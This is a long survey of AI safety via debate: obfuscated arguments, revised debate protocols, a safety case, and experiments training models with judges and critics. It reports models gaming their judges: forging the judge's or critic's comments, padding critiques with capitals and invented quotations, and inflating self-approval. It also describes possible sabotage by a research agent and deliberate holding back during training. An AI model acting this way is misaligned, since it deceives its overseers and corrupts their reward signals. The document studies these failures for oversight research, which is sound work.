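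Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there isn't one. Honest physics arguments were harder to tell from dishonest ones, because they also grew long. An expert may reach an answer through a shortcut learned from experience, but has to spell out every step for a layperson. In two honest arguments that the team mapped, about thirty claims covered less than half of the whole. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to ask.

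A commenter on the post proposed that the debaters argue about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's grounds for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. In an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said she might find a mechanics argument fishy if it used forces where energy would be simpler. She would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics, and a lay judge is in that position on every subject.

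### From PSPACE to MA

The problem arises because the theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. An unlimited honest debater would factor RSA-2048 and point to the false half. Real models are limited, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that clever internal concepts would let a model work through an argument too large to write out. They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, they conclude, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

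MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. A problem is in MA if Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, can prove "yes" answers to Arthur, a polynomial-time checker who may flip coins. When the answer is "yes", some polynomial-length proof must make Arthur accept with high probability, and when it is "no", he must reject every proof with high probability. MA is therefore NP with a checker who can flip coins, and Alice could already prove "yes" answers to NP problems without an opponent. In the worst case, the opponent adds almost nothing to the range of questions that debate can settle.

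An opponent can still save the judge's time. Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument at the start, so that each can point to an unsupported step in the other's. The reply was that this is close to how people would run debate in practice, but works only for arguments short enough to write down.

This excludes much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can prove it to a layperson step by step. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that analyses a physics problem in terms of energy because that approach worked better on past problems. To defend this choice in a debate, the model would need to recall how well each approach worked across its training data, which it has no reason to store. She and Christiano hoped that imitative generalization, the search for models of the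 world that people can understand, might cover such knowledge.

### How common the problem is

There is little evidence that people can build these arguments at will. Barnes told Filan that the team had written several and judged by eye that they would work, but hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" it. Rohin Shah, in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021), was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice and thought methods for making models robust might deal with it.

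A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) pointed out that the dishonest debater has to spread the doubt thinly over many steps. This is easy with prime factors but may be hard in other subjects, and perhaps researchers could identify which ones. A reply said that weaker versions of the problem are common. If someone asks for the best plan, a debater can offer the best she has found while suspecting that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases her opponent can refute her if he gets more computing time, whereas extra time spent searching for a prime factor helps little until the factor is found.

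The argument resumed when *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol that limits obfuscation under added assumptions. Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem is, since the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She thought the problem might turn out to be rare, either because her own recipe fails for most claims or because honest debaters usually have a compact argument that survives a few errors. She said the physics debaters may simply have used poor tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case, asked why the new result shouldn't change people's views significantly. To measure how often robust arguments exist, he proposed using questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another,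 where only the debaters see the proof.

Barnes and Irving largely agreed about experiments. Irving thought most studies since the original paper had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted to test whether well-trained judges who engage deeply reach the right answer "with very high reliability". She argued that showing debate beats a baseline by a significant margin takes many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow. Sample-size calculations support her argument. An experimenter needs about 250 debates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 84% and 74% in the story debates. By contrast, 29 right verdicts in a row would be enough to reject, at the usual 5% level, the possibility that judges are right 90% of the time or less.

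Human judges scored 84% and 88% in the two main story experiments, below the 90% standard, although some questions in the first were ambiguous. Even a higher score would be little evidence about obfuscated arguments unless the dishonest debaters were good at making them. The discussion under the 2020 post raised the possibility that people are naturally poor at this and that models could learn to do it well.

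## Repaired debate protocols and the assumptions they need

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, obfuscated arguments can make debate fail. Since 2023, theorists have designed protocols for debaters with realistic limits. These protocols change the rules so that debaters no longer gain from making obfuscated arguments, but they don't find the hidden flaws in those arguments, and the new rules also reject some sound arguments.

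### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removes the recursion. Alice has to write out her argument in full, and Bob can stop her at any step he thinks is wrong. The honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest side does exponentially more. In the 2018 theorem, the honest side might have needed exponential work too. The judge's work is also small, which is why the protocol is called "doubly" efficient.

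The task is a computation that sometimes asks a person for a judgement, such as a set of instructions for reviewing a research report. People don't always agree, so the theory treats each judgement as random. Perhaps 70% of people would call a certain paragraph misleading. Alice claims that the whole computation ends in "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the procedure:

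1. Alice states the probability that the next step gives a 1.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the step gives a 1, and otherwise a 0.
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute Alice's latest probability. The judge then estimates it from many independent human answers, and Alice loses if hers is too far off.
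5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last step decides it.

Steps 2 and 3 stop Alice from choosing the noise in a simulation to suit herself, which the 2018 proposal allowed. Suppose she states 70% and picks 0.55, and Bob picks 0.80. The sum is 1.35, and its fractional part, 0.35, is below 0.70, so the step gives a 1. The result is random as long as at least one of them picked at random.

An honest Alice wins a true claim with probability at least two-thirds, provided that small errors can't build up too far. Specifically, there must be a fixed K such that if every human probability shifts by at most δ, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by at most Kδ. Without this condition, Alice could change the outcome by misstating the probability at every step by an amount too small to dispute. Even for K = 1, the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in the disputed probability, which requires about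 twenty million human answers under the protocol's formula. That number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and the formula's constants are better suited to the proof than to practical use, but it is still a lot of supervision. Holland and colleagues add that even honest debaters can choose among winning arguments to influence the judge on other matters.

The count is far lower if the judge is a known procedure that never errs, as in *Debate is efficient with your time*, where Bob points to one gate of a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the bound at log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. For s = 2³⁰, about a billion gates, that is 33 bits: 30 to read which gate Bob disputes, one for the output Alice claims for it, and two for its inputs. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit. The judge can't read many fewer, because an answer that depends on all n bits of the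 input requires the judge to read at least log₂ n bits. But Alice has to write out a billion values and Bob has to find the wrong one, so the result again assumes unlimited debaters. It also assumes that everyone knows the circuit, and nobody has one for human judgement. The paper lists both limits as open problems.

Both protocols need the complete argument in writing. For a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. A true answer can't win if its only known justification is too long to write out.

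### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting a question into parts so that nobody has to write everything out. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, whereas in the older recursive debate he had to pick the false part. Alice, the prover, then has to find a mistake in his probabilities.

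1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability earns Alice a small payment if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high. She then splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they go together.
4. The protocol draws a true or false for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out what these imply for the question. Alice gains if the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
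5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the last level a person judges the claim directly, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

The game is zero-sum. The payoffs grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late more than recovers her earlier losses.

Suppose Alice claims that a long derivation is correct and splits it into ten sections, exactly one of which contains an error. Both debaters can tell that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the error. Under the old rules Bob guesses a section and loses nine times out of ten. Under the new ones he gives the whole derivation 0% and each section 90%, adding that exactly one section is wrong. These numbers agree with each other, so Alice earns nothing from steps 1 and 4. She has to pick a section for a person to judge, and bet on it:

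| Alice's bet on Bob's 90% | If the section is sound (9 in 10) | If it has the error (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

She can't profit unless she knows where the error is. If she splits the section into ten parts and hides the error again, Bob gives each part 99%, and she can win even less. She would have done better to answer "no" at the start, which would have matched Bob's 0% and earned the first payment.

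In this example Bob's numbers are easy to work out. For the general case, the paper proves that whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can produce numbers that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. The bound on how much computation Bob needs contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten, so the splits have to be small. The proof constructs Bob with a learning procedure that nobody can actually run, because it needs the true answers at every step. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but ordinary training would still have to find one.

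The guarantee also now holds on average over a distribution of questions, no longer in the worst case, and at an equilibrium where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response. The paper therefore suggests updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. The guarantee's conditions are also demanding. With a stability parameter of 4 (explained below) and three levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an error rate under 5% only if two conditions, stability and Alice's ability to answer every subclaim that might come up, each fail on at most about one question in 25,600.

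### True answers that lose

In a stable argument, small errors about the parts cause only a limited error about the whole. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion can be off by at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose a drug counts as working if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. An argument with 99 steps that all have to be true has a ρ of 99, because a single wrong step makes it fail.

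An honest Alice can lose with an argument of the second kind. Suppose Alice knows that all 99 steps are true, but the designers set the payments for ρ = 4. With one level of splitting, an honest Alice should earn at least 1/16, or about 0.06. Bob lies, giving the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 98/99, and claims that exactly one step is wrong. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice can only bet that one step deserves more than 98/99. She wins the bet but earns only about 0.01.

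The protocol rejects a true answer when Alice knows only delicate arguments for it, such as long mathematical proofs. One sturdy argument is enough to avoid this, even if many delicate ones exist. Because the protocol can't distinguish a delicate argument from an obfuscated one, its designers consider rejecting a true answer the safe mistake. For mathematics, they suggest asking debaters for proofs that a computer can check. That wouldn't help with the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped, which were also delicate.

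The stability condition has changed since the protocol first appeared in 2025. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected version uses each subclaim's probability on its own.

### A simpler protocol and its limit

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that restores the worst-case guarantee for the same class of questions. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If this sensitivity (the same quantity as ρ) exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last claim.

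Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. If Alice says that two-thirds do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be wrong or misdescribed. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by picking one of the papers she counted at random. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, one bad paper would reverse the result, and she loses because her argument is too fragile.

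Bob needs to understand the structure of the argument, but he doesn't need to know which part is false. Over d levels, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 runs give him a 99% chance of catching the claim at least once. By comparison, if each split has 99 parts, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, not just on average.

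The same calculation applies to obfuscated arguments. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, each claim depends on two others that must both be true, so ρ is 2. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, one of which is wrong. Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error in each run, so he would need about 4,700 runs to be 99% sure of catching it, which is more work than judging every claim. For the argument about the factors of RSA-2048, with about 1,024 halvings, his chance is no better than guessing. Repeating the debate helps only if the designers keep both the sensitivity and the number of levels low, and those limits exclude obfuscated arguments without refuting them.

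Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements. A judge with an honest Bob's help needs at least 52 human answers to be right 90% of the time on an argument with ρ = 4 and three levels. Because the bound applies to each argument separately, they call the protocol instance-optimal. Beating the bound would require knowing something about how people reach their judgements. In classical proof theory, looking inside the checking procedure makes much stronger protocols possible, but they think it implausible that anyone could do the same with a person.

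### Judges with predictable errors

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that these theorems use human judgement as the standard of correctness. A consistent human error, like the judge's mistake about 15 in the prime-counting debate, therefore carries over into the verdict. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats this as a separate weakness of debate.

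In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer a debate towards whatever the judge tends to get wrong. He proposes a jury as a partial remedy. This helps if the jurors' errors are fairly independent, but if jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the result worse. For example, if eleven jurors vote independently and are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. But if a debater finds a question on which each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, less often than any single juror.

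How much a jury helps therefore depends on who is on it. The rhetorical tricks that Liu and colleagues tested moved verdicts in a consistent direction, and adding more similar people to a jury would not remove that kind of error. Language models also seem to share many errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, the best jury of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

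Zhang and colleagues deal with human error in a setting with one adviser and no opponent. A person checks one detail after another and rejects the claim at the first failure. The chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level whatever the adviser does, but a true claim has to pass every check. If the adviser always answers well and the person has a 99% chance of doing each of twenty checks correctly, a true claim is accepted 82% of the time. The proof requires a known limit on how often each check passes a false claim. This limit is known for a conference schedule, because if the schedule violates any of its J requirements, checking one at random finds a conflict with probability at least 1/J. It is much harder to see where such a limit would come from when the claim is that a research plan is sensible.

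### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
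3. The agent stays mostly honest while the company uses it.
4. The setting tolerates the errors that remain.

The first claim depends on what the agent tries during training. A model might avoid certain moves so that training never rewards or punishes them, which researchers call exploration hacking. In prover-estimator debate, developers could in principle tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked, but only if Bob is playing as well as he can. If Bob never challenges a certain kind of false result, a dishonest Alice looks just as successful as an honest one. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for exploration guarantees, which are reasons to believe that training would have found a better strategy if one existed. Experimenters could start by training a model to hold back on purpose, then testing whether further training overcomes this.

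The theorems bear on the second claim, but experiments would still have to measure how often real research questions have sturdy arguments that the model knows, and how often people misjudge the small claims at the end of a debate when a skilled opponent has chosen them. The second measurement can't use a random sample of claims, because a dishonest debater wouldn't choose them at random.

To support the third claim, the company keeps training the agent while it is in use, so that it loses reward if it drifts towards dishonesty. This works only if the setting is low-stakes, which is the fourth claim. In such a setting, the average-case guarantee of prover-estimator debate may be enough, even though the worst-case guarantee is lost. Buhl and colleagues limit their sketch to internal use of a system that isn't extremely superhuman, and leave high-stakes settings to later work.

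Experiments have so far tested only parts of this argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on questions with checkable answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that when a model in training faces an opponent, it fools a language-model judge less.

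## Debate with language-model judges and as a training method

Researchers can use debate to help a judge answer a question, leaving the debaters' weights unchanged, or they can train the debaters with rewards based on the judge's verdicts, as the 2018 proposal describes. The experiments with human judges all used debate in the first way. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only when the debaters have converged in training. Debates between models that were never trained to debate can show whether a judge makes good use of a debate, but not whether training through debate would make a model more honest.

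### Debates judged by weaker models

Experiments are much cheaper with a weaker language model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat a harder baseline, a judge answering alone, when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, as in mathematics and logic, debate's advantage over that baseline was small or absent.

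Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to argue for. The judge accepted that answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training on the judge's verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the chosen answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players, to measure both a model's general ability and its skill in each role of an oversight game. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger of two players should win about ten games in eleven. At that gap in general ability, they estimated that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, compared with 9.4–13.5% for three other games, such as spotting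 a backdoor in a program. Random play almost never wins those other games, but a debate judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the judge in this estimate gained almost nothing from the debate.

The results behind the estimate are more encouraging, because on questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. This suggests that the main problem is the judge's weakness. However, Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other, and they measure general ability by which chatbot answers people prefer.

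### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate where earlier results were weakest, in tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then write rebuttals, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. No model has to defend an answer it rejects, so consultancy is a fairer baseline here than in most earlier experiments.

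The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The experimenters scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for "incorrect", for example, is high only if the judge finds most incorrect solutions and rarely gives that label to a correct one. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

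In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the same team added mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1. "One critique" means the judge saw the solution and the critic's opening, but no rebuttals.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
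| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

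On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing shrank to 7.3 points when the experimenters gave the judge a simpler prompt, so they give the range as 7 to 16. In all three cases, the judge approved wrong solutions less often than under consultancy (by 7.3 to 10 points) and rejected right ones about as often. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because a judge that approves a wrong solution rewards the model for it.

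On mathematics, debate's advantage over consultancy is larger than its advantage over showing the judge only the solution. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well when it saw only the solution. Consultancy had lowered its score because the judge agreed too readily with the consultant. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate gained 15.5 points over consultancy but 4.9 over the solution alone. In the three successes on code and puzzles, debate beat this stricter baseline by 15 to 19 points.

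### When a critic helps

The experimenters propose that debate helps when two conditions hold together:

- The critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge checks what the critic says, and doesn't merely summarise it.

In the two code pairings that gained nothing, the critic was about as good a classifier as the judge, so it had nothing to add. The judges also checked less. Among the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the share that rested on its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. In the three successful pairings, judges checked in at least 78% of cases in every format. Models verified solutions better than they wrote them in every pairing, so this doesn't explain why only some pairings succeeded.

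Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters, or whether both just reflect weaker models. The figures on checking also come only from correct verdicts. On another measure, recall (the share of cases labeled correctly), the judge in the larger Qwen pairing scored 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were often just approving whatever the critic said.

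A commenter objected that this isn't adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", since the critic is free to agree. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracies, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful code and puzzle pairings, so the choice of macro-F1 doesn't explain the result. They accepted that the game isn't adversarial, so their finding applies to a critic that tries to help, not to the deceptive opponent covered by the 2018 theorem's worst-case guarantee.

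### What the missing value of rebuttals means

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. A single critique gave the whole benefit with less computation.

The theory of debate gets most of its power from many rounds. In the 2018 theorem, debate reaches PSPACE because the number of turns can grow with the size of the question. An experiment in which the second round adds nothing therefore supports the use of critics, but not the part of the theory that distinguishes debate from criticism.

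The experiment doesn't refute the idea that extra rounds help by narrowing the dispute, either. If a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can test that input, so the first critique has already narrowed the dispute to one small step. The rebuttals weren't designed to narrow it further. Both sides wrote them at the same time and discussed the solution as a whole. Measuring how much extra rounds help would require questions where the judge can't check the first critique, and rules that force the debaters to break it into smaller claims. The experimenters also say that speeches with no effect on a verdict could still be useful in training, which they didn't study.

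### What training does to a lone judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how far reward hacking can go when no opposing debater challenges the answers. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems with little room to reason, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on its verdicts. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

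Stronger judges didn't solve the problem. A model more than three times as large accepted 57% of the wrong answers before this training and 77% after it. Even a panel of three models from different companies, which had to agree unanimously, accepted 55%. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems on its own. The method helps little when the judge can't solve the problem, which is the situation debate is meant for.

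*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes an early experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. Training reinforced the speeches that the judge found more convincing. After training, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate than when judging the untrained model's debates. Training a consultant in the same way didn't improve accuracy. The debater learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant mostly repeated itself.

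Letting the debaters rebut each other seems to have added little to judges' accuracy. Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when they read two consultants who argued for opposite answers and never saw each other's speeches. With one consultant, they were right 68% of the time. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing a case for each answer. The experimenters assigned the answers, so the model couldn't learn to give better ones. They measured the judge's accuracy, not the accuracy of the model's own answers, which is what a developer who trains with debate cares about.

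### Training with a critic at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment much closer to the 2018 proposal. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, called the policy, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge whose weights stayed frozen. The questions were competition mathematics problems with known answers, which they used to measure progress but not to give rewards. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

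Each round of training went like this:

1. Alice, the policy in its first role, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, the same policy with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
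5. Training updates the shared weights on both roles.

The experimenters compared this with a single-player baseline, in which the judge sees only Alice's solution, and with training on the true answers. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached on problems that weren't used for training.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
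| True answers | 77.3% |

The score was 77.30% with true answers, 74.74% with debate and 72.63% with the judge alone, so debate recovered 2.11 points of a 4.67-point gap, or 45%. Both differences are small, which makes this percentage sensitive to noise. The result for true answers comes from a single run, and at the lower end of its interval, 75.85%, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. The stated 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's is also too high, because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

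After accuracy peaked in the baseline, it fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also agreed less and less with the truth, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. With a critic, this coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak accuracy is more useful than one that reaches a similar peak only briefly.

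In the baseline, Alice learned to cheat crudely by inserting comments that posed as the judge's or Bob's. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice didn't learn these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

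Two other ideas for protecting the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the policy learned to fool it faster than in the baseline. Requiring Alice to write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her accuracy then declined quickly.

### Word limits and dishonest critics

The critic, Bob, can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because of the judge's bias toward longer text, and accuracy collapsed. The main experiment therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The experimenters think debate training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

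Even with the limit, Bob didn't become honest. One version of his prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for votes against Alice, and late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because only Alice's first answer matters after training. They compare him to a defence lawyer, whose job is to make the strongest possible case.

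This departs from the hope in 2018 that both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium. It also weakens the reward for Alice, who sometimes loses with a correct solution. The 150-word limit hinders honest critics as well as dishonest ones, since a subtle error may take longer to explain.

In another experiment at about the same time, the critic did overpower the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended higher than with the judge alone. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, confident language. In a version with four turns, the critic first called the solution correct and then attacked it in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

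| Design choice | Google DeepMind | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for learning | Mostly solved by the policy at the start |
| Private reasoning | Not deliberately restricted | At most 768 tokens (word fragments) |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Fell as the critic learned |

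Brown-Cohen and Kenton emphasise how hard the problems are. The Qwen policy could already solve most of its problems, which they think is why the other team cut the policy's reasoning short. Their own preliminary runs suggest that the length of the critique matters at least as much, because their critic also overpowered the judge when its critiques had no length limit. The critic spoke last in both designs. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, and the published Qwen curves come from a single random seed, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

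A proposer can improve even as its judge gets worse, because the reward only has to be generally higher for right solutions than for wrong ones. If a harsh critique brings a right solution down to one vote in eight and a wrong one down to none, training still favours the right one. Developers get a better model this way, but they can't rely on the judge's verdicts. Training fails once the critic wins every vote whatever the solution, since right and wrong solutions then earn the same reward.

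### Weaker judges and a right of reply

Brown-Cohen and Kenton also weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debate. Its verdicts were then more reliable with a critic than without one, and more reliable still when Alice could reply to the critique. The reply had given no advantage with the normal judge. With the weakened judge and the reply, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy in the two-turn debate with the normal judge.

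This is the best evidence so far that an extra round can matter, and it fits the idea that debate should help most when the judge is least able to decide alone. It is also consistent with the null result for rebuttals in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which concerned single verdicts and judges that could often check a critique themselves. But the debaters didn't narrow their dispute to one step the way the theory describes. Bob often invented quotations or claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics once it had heard both sides.

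### Does the critic need training?

In the 2018 game, the opponent improves as the model does. A fixed critic would be much cheaper, so it matters whether the opponent has to improve. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested this without updating any weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The experimenters then imitated training by selecting the outputs that the judge scored best for each side. Taking the best of ten solutions represented some training of the proposer, and taking the most damaging of ten critiques did the same for the critic. One problem took 52,500 model calls and cost about $500, so the main test covered only 28 problems.

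When the judge alone selected solutions to programming problems, the proposer's win rate rose but its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques had no further measurable effect. A reply from the proposer helped on programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

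In preliminary training runs, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that this result did not hold. With a frozen critic, the policy did about as well as with the judge alone, or worse, and they conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. If the result had held, a frozen critic would have been enough and the adversarial game would have added nothing.

The two findings may be compatible. Choosing among ten samples can only find a trick that the model already produces fairly often on that problem. Over long training, a model can discover a trick that works on every problem, such as Alice's faking of comments from the judge, and a fixed critic never learns to answer it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit of its method and adds that noise would have hidden small effects of a better critic. The evidence from real training deserves more weight here, but it comes from preliminary runs that the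 experimenters describe in one sentence.

### How close training comes to the theory

The theorem and the safety case both depend on training reaching strong play. Brown-Cohen and Kenton checked this by matching each version of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of the opponent. Both players improved early on and seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training. The experiment showed no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that were a concern in the 2018 paper.

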